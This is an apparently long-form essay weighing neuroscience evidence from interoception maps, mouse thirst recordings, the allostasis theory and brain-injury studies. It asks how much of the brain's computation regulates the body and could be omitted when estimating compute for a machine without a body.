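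People who lose part of the cerebellum later in life become clumsy and unsteady, but they aren't paralysed. Some also develop what the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann named cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. Marek and colleagues associate it with damage to the outer rear part of the cerebellum, and list difficulties with working memory and switching between tasks as symptoms. These cognitive problems tend to be milder than the movement problems, and the evidence for them in adults is mixed. Fiez and Stoodley attribute this partly to studies that group patients together regardless of where the damage is. They also think the rest of the brain compensates well enough for many patients to score in the normal range, though these patients may be slower, less accurate or worse at learning something new.

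For compute estimates, people born without a cerebellum are a better comparison than adults who injure theirs, because an engineer wants to know what a system can do if it never had one. Adult injuries are more useful to a doctor studying what a healthy cerebellum does, since a brain that grew up without one has reorganised to compensate. People born without a cerebellum learn to talk and walk with about a fifth of the usual neurons and roughly nine-tenths of the usual synapses. But Carlsmith's standard is the ability to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, and no known case comes close to showing that a person without a cerebellum could meet it.

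Fiez and Stoodley propose that the cerebellum lets people learn from few examples, and note that large language models train on more words than anyone encounters in a lifetime. If they are right, leaving the cerebellum's work out of a machine could reduce the computation needed to run it but increase the amount needed to train it.

### What a machine without a body could leave out

The part of the cerebellum that serves movement is the strongest candidate for omission. It makes up 20 to 33 per cent of the cerebellum and has 16 to 27 per cent of the brain's neurons, but only about 1 to 4 per cent of its synapses. A program with no limbs, eyes or vocal tract could presumably do without most of this part, although some of the same tissue seems to help with attention. A robot would need at least some of it, so the reduction comes from having nothing to move rather than from leaving out bodily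 regulation.

Researchers have linked bodily regulation to some cells in the deep nuclei and an unknown, perhaps small, amount of the tissue that sends them signals. No published map assigns it a larger region. The remaining two-thirds or more of the cerebellum connects to the parts of the cortex used for planning, memory and language. An engineer might be able to shrink or omit that part if granule cells turn out to be redundant, but the same reduction would be possible in a machine with a body.

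## How widely do signals about the body spread through the brain?

Probably well below 1 per cent of the brain's neurons are dedicated to regulating the body, but signals about the body travel far beyond them. In mice, thirst alone changed the firing of about a third of the neurons that researchers sampled across the forebrain and midbrain. The share of neurons involved in regulating the body could therefore be very large, but we can't infer much from this about the share that could be removed, because a neuron can respond to thirst and still do nearly all of its work on something else.

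### From the stomach to the cortex and back

When a meal stretches the stomach wall, nerve endings there fire faster. The vagus nerve carries their signals to the nucleus of the solitary tract, the cluster of neurons in the medulla that also receives signals about blood pressure. Thin fibres that enter the spinal cord carry other signals from the body, including those for pain and temperature. Both routes lead to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the pons, and to the thalamus, which passes the signals to the middle and back of the insula. *Evidence for a large-scale brain system supporting allostasis and interoception in humans* (Kleckner, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calls this area the primary interoceptive cortex.

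Other signals arrive in the blood. Neurons in the subfornical organ, a tiny structure deep in the brain, respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. They excite the median preoptic nucleus in the hypothalamus, which sends signals to many other regions. *From Thirst to Satiety* summarises tracing studies in rodents that have followed signals about fluid balance through the thalamus to the insula and the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of each hemisphere.

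Some branches lead to areas that seem unrelated to the body. The lateral geniculate nucleus, for instance, is the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system* that it also receives input from the parabrachial nucleus.

The return path starts mainly in the front of the insula and in the cingulate cortex. In monkeys, cats and rats, axons run from these areas directly to the hypothalamus, the parabrachial nucleus and the nucleus of the solitary tract, which control the heart, the gut and hormone release. The direct paths to the brainstem are well established. Katsumi and colleagues hypothesize that the same cortical neurons also send copies of their commands to the areas for movement, sight, hearing and touch, so that those areas can anticipate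 what the body is about to do. If so, almost the whole cortex receives some information about bodily regulation.

### Two maps of the human system

Kleckner's and Zhang's teams looked for these paths in living people using resting fMRI scans, as Buckner and his colleagues did for the cerebellum. They chose small starting regions already known to sense or control the inside of the body and searched the rest of the brain for matching activity. The later study used a stronger magnet, which gives a sharper picture of the small clusters in the brainstem.

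| | Kleckner and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 280, then another 270 as a check | 90 |
| Magnet | 3 tesla | 7 tesla |
| Scanning time per person | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Starting regions | 8 | 21 |
| Connections known from animals that also appeared in people | 92% | over 96% |
| Matching networks in the cortex | default mode, salience | default mode, salience, somatomotor |

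The salience network responds to things that matter to the person, and the somatomotor network handles touch and movement. Both studies found that the system includes many of the cortex's most densely interconnected areas. The 7 tesla maps also included the hippocampus, the lateral geniculate nucleus and the superior colliculus, which neuroscientists usually associate with memory and vision.

The match with animal anatomy shows that the method rarely misses a known connection, but a method that marked every pair of regions as connected would score 100 per cent. Both teams therefore also tested a region of the parietal cortex that has no known role in controlling the organs. In the 7 tesla study, this region had consistent links to only four of the deeper starting regions, so the method can distinguish connected from unconnected regions to some extent. Three of the connections that Zhang and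 colleagues failed to find join the hypothalamus to clusters in the brainstem, including the group in the medulla that contains the nucleus of the solitary tract. These connections are among the brain's most important for regulating the body, and the scanner missed them, probably because the signals from such small structures are noisy.

The links can also be weak. Two starting regions counted as connected in the 7 tesla study if their average correlation differed reliably from zero. With 90 people, an average about a fifth as large as the standard deviation between people is enough. A larger sample would detect even weaker links, making the system appear larger.

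This makes it hard to say what fraction of the cortex belongs to the system, and neither team gives one. We can estimate a rough upper limit from the measurements by Marek and his colleagues, cited earlier in connection with the cerebellum. Networks for vision and hearing take up 15.4 per cent of the cortex's surface, and the frontoparietal network takes up 10 per cent. Excluding these leaves about 75 per cent. The system's three networks occupy only part of the rest, which also includes other association networks. The limit is approximate because the maps extend into a few visual and frontal areas.

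### A dispute about the 2017 map

In *Is "Allostasis" The Brain's Essential Function?*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2017) asked how much of the first study was evidence and how much was speculation. Neuroskeptic accepted that the regions are connected and that some of them regulate the body, but saw no reason to conclude that the whole network is organised around that function. The entire brain is interconnected, the blogger argued, so by the same reasoning it could be called a network for controlling Neuroskeptic's left thumb. The proposed system could equally well be described as part of the salience network, rather than the salience network as part of the proposed system.

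The study included one test of behaviour, in which 41 people rated how aroused they felt by 90 emotive photographs while the researchers measured how much they sweated. The ratings matched the sweating more closely in people with a stronger link between the back of the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex. Neuroskeptic accepted this result but thought it limited, because it concerns one link between two regions.

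Kleckner and his senior colleague Lisa Feldman Barrett replied that they had never claimed regulation was the networks' only function, or even the main one. They think the networks contribute to memory, language and perception while also regulating the body. This answers the complaint about the name, but it is a weaker claim than the paper's statement that emotion, memory and decision-making "can all be explained by their reliance on allostasis". Even the weaker claim goes beyond the data, because scans of people at rest can't show that a region is regulating the heart while it retrieves a memory. The paper presents this idea as a hypothesis for future research.

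The maps support the claim that a large share of the cortex is involved in regulating the body. They provide no evidence that these areas are dedicated to that task, and Kleckner and Barrett don't believe they are.

### Heartbeats, breathing and blood flow

fMRI has a particular weakness when the subject is the body, because the heart and lungs determine how much oxygenated blood reaches the brain. If someone breathes less deeply for a while, carbon dioxide builds up and widens the brain's blood vessels, so the signal changes over large areas even if no neuron alters its firing. Breathing also moves the head slightly. The heart beats faster than most scans can follow, so its pulse can show up as a false slow rhythm.

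Katsumi and colleagues cite evidence that the heart's activity at rest correlates with slow changes in blood oxygen in the default mode and salience networks. This could mean that these networks control the heart, that they receive signals from it, or only that the heart changes their blood supply. Kleckner and colleagues acknowledge that slow correlations of this kind may come from blood vessels rather than neurons, but note that their maps agree with the connections found in animals. This agreement makes a purely vascular explanation unlikely, but doesn't show how much of any one correlation comes from blood flow. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem, but didn't eliminate it, by subtracting signals that followed head movement and signals from white matter and the brain's fluid-filled spaces.

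Better evidence would come from methods that don't depend on blood. Each heartbeat sets off a small electrical response in the cortex, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their results against it. Katsumi and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which people's perception of sights and sounds varied with their heartbeat and breathing. These experiments suggest that the rhythms of the organs affect perception, but they can't show how many neurons are involved. Counting neurons requires electrodes in the brain, which researchers have used on a large scale in mice.

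### Thirst across the mouse brain

Allen, Chen and colleagues, in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 regions of the forebrain and midbrain in 21 mice that had been kept short of water. Licking a spout gave the mice water after one odour but not after another. The mice performed an average of 226 trials before they had drunk enough and stopped responding. The researchers then presented the odours about 78 more times.

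In thirsty mice, an odour that signalled water triggered activity in the areas for smell within about 150 milliseconds. The activity spread to every recorded region within about 300 milliseconds, before the first lick at 860 milliseconds. During the task, 54 per cent of neurons changed their firing. Once the mice had drunk enough, the same odour produced only a brief response in many regions.

The researchers also looked at the second or so before each odour arrived, when the mouse had nothing to respond to. The firing of 35 per cent of neurons (8,395) still depended on whether the mouse was thirsty. Of these, 4,584 fired less after the mouse had drunk and 3,811 fired more, so overall activity changed much less than the number of affected neurons might suggest.

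Thirst is not the only thing that can change during a session. The mice might also become less alert, and the electrodes can shift. Any neuron whose firing drifts over the same hour, for whatever reason, will seem to respond to thirst. To address this, Allen and colleagues ran a second experiment in seven mice, using light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ after the animals had drunk their fill. The mice started licking for water again. Of the neurons that had fired less as the mice drank, 67 per cent now fired more, and of those that had fired more, 71 per cent now fired less. When the light went off, the mice stopped licking again.

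A gradual drift could not reverse direction on cue like this, so much of the effect must be real. But the neurons may be responding to alertness or readiness to move rather than to water, since thirst increases both.

The 35 per cent figure also can't be applied directly to people, because the recordings didn't include the cerebellum, which holds 80 per cent of human neurons, and didn't sample each region in proportion to its size. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* reports a route in people from the median preoptic nucleus to the intention to drink, through the default mode, salience and frontoparietal networks. This fits the findings in mice, but it relies on fMRI correlations, which don't show how many neurons are involved.

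Thirst alone explains, on average, less than about 12 per cent of the variation in these neurons' firing (strictly, of a related measure called deviance). Allen and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted each neuron's firing, trial by trial, from thirst, the odour and the mouse's behaviour together. On average, the model explained 17 per cent of the variation in neurons that took part in the task and 6 per cent in the others, or about 12 per cent over all the neurons.

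Individual neurons can be far more sensitive. In one neuron in the prefrontal cortex, firing before the odour had a correlation of −0.83 with the animal's state, so the state accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation from trial to trial. The researchers picked that neuron to illustrate the effect, and it is unlikely to be typical. Across the whole recorded population, the difference between thirsty and sated mice accounted for 19.6 per cent of the variation, but this figure is based on averages over many trials, and averaging removes most of the activity unrelated to the task.

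### Movement and reward

Other signals also reach many neurons, as thirst does. The largest survey of this kind comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of 12 laboratories that all trained mice on the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports its recordings from 139 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to move a pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre, and earned water for correct turns. The electrodes picked up 621,733 units, many of them mixtures of several cells, and the main analyses used 62,857 clearly separated neurons in 201 regions.

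Only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded differently to a pattern on the left than to one on the right in the first tenth of a second after it appeared, and 4 per cent reflected the coming choice. But the researchers could tell from activity in almost any region whether the mouse had just received water. In most regions, more than half of the neurons also changed their firing with at least one movement of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue. Some of the apparent response to reward is probably a response to licking, because activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second as the mice drank, in time with the tongue.

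These widespread signals explain very little of the variation in each neuron's firing. Meshulam and colleagues removed one factor at a time from a model of each neuron's firing and measured how much worse the model became. Removing reward made the largest difference, and reward accounted for an average of 0.86 per cent of the variation. This method underestimates each factor because it leaves out variation that another factor could also explain. Firing is also erratic over fractions of a second, so no factor is likely to explain much of it.

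Researchers can predict more of the brain's activity when they measure behaviour in more detail. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) reached the conclusion in the title of *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* by including movements that the task did not require. In the mouse's visual cortex, where a microscope can follow about 11,000 neurons at once, running speed, pupil size and whisker movements together predict about 11 per cent of the variation in the main patterns of activity, while a detailed video of the face predicts 21 per cent. A low figure may therefore only mean that researchers measured the wrong thing, or too few things. The same could be true of signals from the organs, which nobody has measured in comparable detail.

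For the purpose of a discount, movement is separate from the state of the body, so none of these percentages belongs in the involved share. But they help us interpret that share, because they show how little we can conclude from the presence of a signal. In the International Brain Laboratory's recordings, activity in part of the hypothalamus was among the clearest indicators of which way a mouse was about to turn a wheel and how fast it was turning it. This doesn't show that the hypothalamus's function is to control wheel-turning. Likewise, we can't safely infer that the visual cortex regulates water balance because its neurons fire differently in a thirsty animal.

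The visual cortex also shows how one set of neurons can carry two signals that can be separated. Suppose a picture makes neuron A fire 12 times a second and neuron B fire 8 times, and running adds 3 spikes a second to both. A cell that subtracts B's rate from A's gets 4 whether or not the mouse is running. Similarly, across thousands of neurons, the patterns that represent pictures and those that represent behaviour are almost independent, apart from a shared effect on the overall level of firing. The signal about behaviour could disappear without damaging the signal about the picture, but neurons A and B would both still be needed.

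### Why the removable share can be small

Suppose that a region has 1,000 neurons and that thirst affects half of them, so the involved share is 50 per cent. Take one of the affected neurons. It fires 11 times a second on average when the animal is thirsty and 9 times when it is not, and the animal spends half its time in each state. The overall average is 10. Thirst moves the rate 1 spike above or below that average, which contributes a variance of 1² = 1. If the neuron's firing varies with a standard deviation of 5 spikes a second, its total variance is 5² = 25. The share that thirst explains is:

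1 / 25 = 4 per cent

With enough trials, a researcher would easily detect a difference between 11 and 9. But thirst explains only 4 per cent of the variation in this neuron's activity, and an average of 2 per cent across the whole region, including the half of neurons that don't respond to thirst.

Now an engineer copies the region into software and removes thirst. She can't delete any neurons, because all of them do other work. She can delete the synapses that bring in the signal. If each neuron has 5,000 synapses, and 50 of those on each affected neuron carry news of thirst, she removes:

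(500 × 50) / (1,000 × 5,000) = 0.5 per cent

The removable share is 0.5 per cent, a hundredth of the involved share, assuming that 50 synapses per neuron carry signals about the body. The total number of spikes hardly changes if thirst makes some neurons fire more and others fire less, as it did in Allen's mice. Nobody has measured how many synapses carry these signals, and if there were 500 per neuron, the removable share would be 5 per cent.

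The saving can be even smaller when a signal only adjusts a neuron's gain, meaning how strongly it responds to its other inputs. A simple model of such a neuron is:

output = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀)

Each x is an input, each w is the strength of a synapse, and g is the gain. The part in brackets takes 5,000 multiplications and 4,999 additions, and applying the gain takes one more multiplication. Fixing g at a constant value would save one operation in 10,000, even if thirst doubles g and so explains much of the neuron's variation. The proportion of variance that a signal explains is therefore a poor measure of how much computation it requires.

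A shortage of food seems to act in a similarly general way in the visual cortex of mice. Padamsey and colleagues (*Neuron*, 2022) found that when food is short, neurons there save energy by letting in less current at their excitatory synapses. Their resting potentials also move closer to the firing threshold, which helps make up for the weaker inputs. These changes affect how the cells respond to inputs in general, and don't require them to compute anything about food. Recordings from fruit flies suggest why so many circuits might receive such signals. Most neurons in the fly's brain change their activity when the fly runs, and *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* proposes that specialised circuits receive information about the wider situation in which they operate.

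The first of two good objections to this argument is that thirst is only one signal. The brain also tracks hunger, temperature, blood pressure, breathing and much else, and the brain-wide recordings have covered very few of these. If ten such signals each used a different 0.5 per cent of the synapses, the removable share would rise to 5 per cent, which is still far below the involved share but ten times the figure for thirst alone.

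The other objection is that working out what g should be might take a lot of computation even if applying it takes little, especially when the brain predicts a need that hasn't yet arisen. An engineer who sets g to a fixed value can also leave out whatever computed it. If a few thousand cells in the hypothalamus do most of that computation, leaving them out saves a negligible amount. If the cortex does it, using memories of where water was and how long the last drink lasted, the saving could be larger in principle, but the engineer would have to keep those memories because they also serve other purposes. Recordings of which neurons respond to thirst can't show where the brain computes g.

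A developer who set software's thirst to a constant value would also need to choose that value carefully. In mice that had drunk enough, it was much harder to tell from neural activity which odour was present, and in many regions the researchers could do little better than guess. Software with its thirst permanently set to "sated" might ignore the task altogether. Allen's experiment with light came close to testing a constant set to "thirsty". The mice didn't need water, but artificially activating one small group of cells restored their licking and most of the brain-wide activity that went with it. Activity in several regions at the front and back of the cortex still reflected satiety, yet the mice did the task anyway. For a task this simple, the rest of the brain needed a signal that motivated action, but the signal didn't have to match the body's actual state.

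## Is regulating the body the brain's main purpose?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues at Northeastern University argue that the brain's core function is to regulate the body, and that thinking developed to help with this. Their view is much closer to treating thinking and regulation as one activity than as two separable ones. If they are one activity, an engineer couldn't remove the regulation without damaging the thinking, so nothing should be deducted from the brain's computation when estimating what a machine without a body would need. Such a machine might need only a small part of that computation if the two could be separated.

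### Sterling's principles

The theory grew out of the work of Sterling and Eyer, who noticed in the 1980s that many of the body's important variables don't stay near a constant value. *Stratodynamics* gives the example of the hormone cortisol, which rises before a person wakes.

By 2004 Sterling had developed this into six principles, which *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* lists. The first is that organisms are designed for efficiency. Efficiency requires trade-offs, which the brain manages. For example, blood that goes to the legs during a run can't also go to the gut. Efficiency also requires the brain to predict what the body will need. Sensors have to adapt their sensitivity to the expected inputs, and the organs that respond have to adapt their output to the expected demand. The sixth principle is that predictive regulation depends on behaviour, whose neural mechanisms also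 adapt.

The sixth principle involves most of cognition. No reflex can make water, so an animal that will be thirsty tomorrow has to remember where the river is. The other five principles may need much less. An internal clock could time the morning rise in cortisol. *When prediction fails* describes an experiment in which European sea bass reacted less strongly and released less cortisol when a visual cue warned them of a stressful event one minute ahead. A sea bass has a tiny brain compared with ours, so predictive regulation doesn't in itself require a large cortex.

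### "It's not the thought that counts"

Theriault, Katsumi and their colleagues, including Barrett, made the case for putting allostasis first in *It's not the thought that counts*, a review published in the journal *Neuron* in 2025. NeuroBriefs' *Plot Twist* (2026) summarises the review, and Katsumi and colleagues had already set out much of the supporting evidence in 2022. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

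1. The organs have competing demands, and only the brain can coordinate them.
2. Prediction does this better than reaction, because a reactive system adapts only after an error, and any error could be fatal.
3. Brains evolved to do this job.
4. The system that does it organises signalling across the whole brain, including areas associated with reasoning, such as the prefrontal cortex.
5. Allostasis is therefore the brain's core function, and cognition and emotion are later additions that serve it.

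The second premise is the easiest to accept. Barrett gives an example in The New York Times' *Your Brain Is Not for Thinking*. Water takes about 20 minutes to reach the bloodstream, but a thirsty person feels better within seconds of drinking. The brain has learned that water will help, so it stops the thirst before the water gets there.

The evidence for the third premise comes from evolution and embryology. Katsumi and colleagues point out that as vertebrates grew larger, they needed better senses, new systems for breathing, circulation and waste disposal, and a way to coordinate all of these. In the embryo, the brain, the senses and the systems of internal organs develop from neighbouring places. But the same history would also fit a theory that brains evolved to control movement. *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (2026) connects regulation and movement, arguing that regulating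 energy became harder once organisms could move, because movement uses a lot of energy. If so, it may be impossible to say which job came first.

Some neuroscientists outside the group agree about what brains are for. In Thomasy's *A Neural Thermostat Sets the Intensity of Immune Responses*, Charles Zuker of Columbia University says that the brain evolved to be "the master controller and regulator of the body". He was discussing a small set of neurons in the mouse brainstem that plays a large part in setting the strength of immune responses, a vital function.

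The review's conclusion could be a claim about how brains work or advice about how to study them. Theriault, announcing the review on social media, wrote that brain function is "most productively framed in terms of its core regulatory function". That framing could be productive even if most of the brain's operations don't regulate the body.

### How predictions about the body could shape thought

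Sennesh and colleagues explain the proposed mechanism using dodgeball, a game in which two teams throw balls at each other. A player's muscles need oxygen and glucose, so her heart and lungs have to work faster, while her temperature has to stay within a narrow range. The researchers distinguish resources that the body keeps fairly stable, such as blood glucose, from the processes it speeds up or slows down to keep them stable, such as sweating. The brain has to set the pace of these processes in advance, and the right pace depends on what happens in the game. If two opponents are about to throw, the player will soon need to jump, so her brain has to predict what they will do in order to predict what her body will need.

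Sennesh and colleagues describe this with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system along a desired path. In simplified form, the brain gives each situation a value:

V(s) = expected value of [J(s₁) + J(s₂) + J(s₃) + …]

Here s is the brain's estimate of the present situation, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the situations likely to follow. J scores how closely the body keeps to an efficient path. The brain chooses actions that lead to high values. Because interoception supplies the scores, the researchers suggest that the brain may not need a separate reward system.

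Katsumi and colleagues propose where in the cortex this happens. They think the commands that regulate the organs start in a ring of areas called the limbic cortex and double as predictions for the senses. The sensory areas send back errors wherever a prediction was wrong. Other signals set how much weight each error gets, according to how useful it is likely to be for regulating the body. A dodgeball player would therefore learn more from a misjudged dodge that left her winded than from the unexpected colour of a spectator's shirt.

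*Categorization is 'baked' into the brain* (Barrett and Miller, 2026) extends the account to how we sort things into categories. Barrett and Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that the brain starts with a rough plan of action, based on similar past situations, and that this plan shapes how it processes sensory input from the beginning. In the traditional view, the brain first detects an object's features and then matches them to a category stored in memory. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026) illustrates Barrett's view of emotion with a person being chased by a dog. In her view, the category "fear" is partly a plan to run or fight, which includes a faster heartbeat and tense muscles.

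Barrett and Miller's main evidence is a gradient in the structure of the cortex. At the sensory end, many small neurons carry detailed information, such as the position of each patch of light. Towards the limbic end, the neurons are larger, fewer and more densely connected, and their activity changes over seconds or minutes instead of milliseconds. They interpret this as compression, in which incoming signals lose detail and become a summary that can also serve as a plan for the muscles and organs. In the other direction, in their view, the brain expands the plan into detailed predictions.

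More than three decades of work tracing connections in monkeys and other mammals supports the anatomy, but how signals flow through it is less certain. Barrett and Miller acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether the cortex has a single hierarchy, and that some have proposed parallel streams, an order that changes with the task, or no hierarchy. The anatomy also doesn't show what a signal represents. An axon from the limbic cortex might help the visual cortex predict the path of a ball without carrying any information about the heart.

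The gradient in neuron density is a reason to doubt that most cortical computation is about the body. If neurons become sparser towards the areas that control the organs, a gram of visual cortex has more neurons than a gram of limbic cortex, and the visual neurons deal with details of the outside world. Each limbic neuron has more connections, so a count of synapses would show a smaller difference.

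### The cortex as a general-purpose learner

The main alternative is that the cortex learns about whatever the animal encounters, and the body supplies some of its goals. Byrnes's theory of learning and steering subsystems is one version of this view. Thirst sets the goal of finding water, and the cortex works out how to find it using the same methods it would use to learn chess. Bodily signals should also spread widely if this view is right, because the cortex needs information about which goal currently matters.

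Jamadar and colleagues treat the brain's own energy use as a constraint on reaching other goals, whereas Sennesh and colleagues treat the body's efficiency as the goal. Jamadar's group describes brain systems that maximise complex, adaptive behaviour while minimising the energy they use, and adds that in humans the balance favours complex behaviour, even though this takes a lot of energy. The two ideas are compatible, since a brain could use little energy itself and also manage the body's energy well, but only Sennesh and colleagues make regulation the purpose of thinking.

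The most direct published criticism comes from Neuroskeptic, who objected, among other things, that the study behind the 2017 brain maps hadn't tested prediction at all. The sharper maps of 2025 leave a similar gap, since Mass General Brigham's *State of the Art 7 Tesla MRI Maps Human Brain* describes linking the system to decision-making and cognition as future work.

Someone who sees the cortex as a general-purpose learner could still accept Barrett's statement, in Northeastern University's *Rigorous science upends the mind-body myth*, that the system behind our feelings also matters for thinking. Seeing the cortex this way also doesn't require the old "triune brain" theory, in which the brainstem handles survival, the limbic system handles emotion and the cortex handles thought, each fairly independently. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) reject that division in *The Brain Is Adaptive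 Not Triune* because emotion and cognition depend on each other and the cortex isn't purely cognitive.

Both sides accept that the brain learns a model, uses it to predict, and combines signals from the body with other signals. They disagree about whether the body's needs determine how the model is organised or only what the animal uses it for.

### Planning a harvest

Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to cut her wheat today or wait three days. If she cuts it today, some of the damp grain will spoil and she will keep 7 tonnes. If she waits, she will get 8 tonnes if the weather stays dry but only 4 if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent, so on average waiting would give her:

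0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 tonnes

She decides to cut the wheat today. She grows it to feed her family, so in that sense the whole calculation serves the body. But its terms represent rain, grain and time, and estimating the chance of rain may require years of memories about clouds and seasons, none of which is information about her digestion.

A computation's purpose is the reason for doing it, and its content is what its variables represent. The farmer's calculation has a bodily purpose, but its content is nearly all about the world. Her family's needs might appear in it as a single number. If they need 5 tonnes to get through the winter, waiting carries a 30 per cent chance of hunger, which would be a reason to cut today even if waiting would yield more on average.

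Brains probably evolved to keep bodies alive, but we can't infer from that purpose how much of their computation is about the body. Eyes also evolved because they help animals survive and reproduce, yet the retina computes facts about light. Nobody would subtract the retina from Moravec's estimate because sight helps people find food. To work out a discount, we need to know how many of the brain's operations are about the body, and how many of those an engineer could leave out.

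The equation from control theory shows the same difference. Only J, the score, has to be about the body. To forecast s₁, s₂ and s₃, the brain also has to predict opponents, weather or prices, which could take far more computation than scoring the results. The designer of a machine without a body would replace J, perhaps with a score for whether a program runs correctly, but would keep most of the forecasting.

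Barrett and Miller could object that purpose and content aren't so independent. They define a category as a group of things similar enough to treat as equivalent for some purpose. A tired walker might treat a log and a chair as equivalent because she can sit on either. The farmer may divide the weather into "good for drying" and "bad for drying" only because she needs to eat. If bodily needs determine which details the brain keeps when it compresses information, they affect even its knowledge of the weather.

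This is a good reason to think that a learning system needs goals, but it doesn't show that the goals have to come from a body, or that using a category means computing anything about a body. A grain merchant's software could learn to distinguish good drying weather from bad because spoiled grain loses money. Large language models have no organs to regulate, and they can write a reasonable harvest plan. They learned from text by people with bodies, so they may have inherited categories that bodily needs first shaped, but they can use those categories without regulating anything.

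Some knowledge about bodies would also have to stay. The farmer's plan depends on how many hours she can work before she is exhausted, and a program that plans for her needs this information too. If she estimates this by imagining how tired she would feel, the circuits that regulate her body may help her answer a cognitive question. The same could be true of a doctor judging a patient's pain. Removing all bodily content from a copy of the brain would therefore make it worse at some cognitive tasks, even though the copy had no body.

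### Could any result count against the theory?

Many of the findings that support the theory don't distinguish it from its rivals. A general-purpose learner would also stop drinking before the water reached its blood, if it had learned that drinking works. It would have dense connections between the cortex and the hypothalamus too.

According to NeuroBriefs, Theriault and his colleagues use Alzheimer's disease to show what their approach can add. People with the disease often have disturbed sleep and metabolism, sometimes before their memory declines. If the brain's main job is regulation, these problems may be part of the core disease, and treating them might slow it. The hypothesis is worth testing, but a successful treatment wouldn't show that cognition exists to serve regulation. Neurons need fuel and sleep whatever they compute, so better metabolism could help memory even if regulation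 isn't the brain's main job.

The theory would be hard to refute if its supporters counted any behaviour as regulating the body, because no action could then be evidence against it. A hunger strike, for example, appears to disrupt this regulation, but someone could argue that it earns the support of a group, which protects the striker's body in the long run.

More specific versions are easier to test. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* considers the proposal that allostasis is formally the same as active inference, a general theory in which brains act to reduce prediction errors. It notes that to show this, researchers would have to specify the model, the errors and the weight given to each error. An experiment could then contradict the theory. Katsumi's account, for example, implies that an error should change the brain's predictions more when it matters to the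 body. Researchers could test this with a game in which two events are equally surprising and earn the same reward, but only one affects the player's temperature or hydration. If people learned equally well from both events, that would be evidence against Katsumi's account.

A harder test would use a task with no obvious bodily stakes, such as sorting abstract shapes. If categories begin as plans in the areas that control the organs, activity there should come before the sorting and influence it. Researchers could block that activity while keeping the animal alert and motivated. If it still learned new categories as quickly as before, that would be good evidence against the strong version of Barrett and Miller's account. Losing the ability to sort shapes at all would instead be good evidence against the general-purpose view. Keeping the animal motivated would be difficult, however, because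 many of the same areas may also contribute to motivation.

### What each side implies for the removable share

The size of a discount depends roughly on two factors:

removable share = share of computation with bodily content × fraction of it that is separable

The values below are invented, but they show how the two sides could end up close together:

| View | Bodily content | Separable fraction | Removable share |
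|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and cognition are inseparable | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| The cortex is a general-purpose learner | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Bodily content is large and separable | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Barrett's group would put the first factor high and the second low. If they are right, there is hardly anything to deduct, however much of the brain helps to regulate the body. Someone who sees the cortex as a general-purpose learner would probably put the first low and the second high, because on that view small, specialised circuits handle most of the regulation. An engineer could leave out many of those circuits, but would have to replace the ones that supply goals and teaching signals.

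Only the last row gives a large discount. It combines one theory's high estimate of bodily content with the other's high estimate of separability, and neither theory supports both.

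## Can injury separate regulation from cognition?

Brain injuries come close to an experiment that removes the circuits regulating the body to see whether thinking survives. Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage destroys cognition but spares regulation and another does the opposite.

To test whether regulation and cognition depend on separate circuits, researchers need patients with only cognition impaired and patients with only regulation impaired. If a patient's breathing and blood pressure are normal after a head injury but she can no longer form memories, the same circuits might still do both jobs, with memory needing them in better condition than breathing does. A second patient with a good memory and erratic blood pressure would count against that explanation, because damage that disrupted regulation should then have impaired memory too.

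Even with a double dissociation, in which some injuries impair only regulation and others only cognition, the two functions could share something they both need. A car's radio and headlights can each fail while the other works, but a flat battery stops both. A double dissociation could also show that regulation is separable without showing whether it takes 1 per cent of the brain's computation or 30.

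### Animals without a forebrain

A surgeon makes an animal decerebrate by cutting across the upper brainstem. The lower brainstem still controls the mouth and many organs, but it no longer exchanges nerve signals with the cortex, the thalamus or the hypothalamus. Rats can live like this for weeks if experimenters feed them through a tube.

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren put liquids directly into the mouths of decerebrate rats so that they could study feeding in animals that no longer approached or sampled food (Grill, 2014, *Ingestive Classics*). In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* (1978), they found that these rats swallowed or rejected tastes with the same movements as intact rats. When short of food, the decerebrate rats also swallowed a taste that they had rejected when full.

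The decerebrate rats could not learn from illness, however. The researchers repeatedly gave rats a new taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride. Intact rats learned to reject the taste, while decerebrate rats kept swallowing it. In *Lack of ingestive compensation to osmotic stimuli in chronic decerebrate rats* (1981), experimenters gave rats water in tiny amounts until they let it run out of their mouths, and the decerebrate rats did not drink more when dehydrated. This makes sense because the subfornical organ, which detects that the blood is too concentrated, is on the other side of the cut. Decerebrate animals also generally cope badly with cold and need a warm room, because the cut disconnects the hypothalamus from the nerves that control shivering and blood flow to the skin.

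In a second study, *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (1978), Grill and Norgren compared 10 decerebrate rats with 12 intact ones. The decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom, well enough to keep their fur in good condition. But if someone pinched their tails or squirted water on them, they ran, jumped and climbed with good coordination. They could move well enough to reach food but showed no tendency to look for it.

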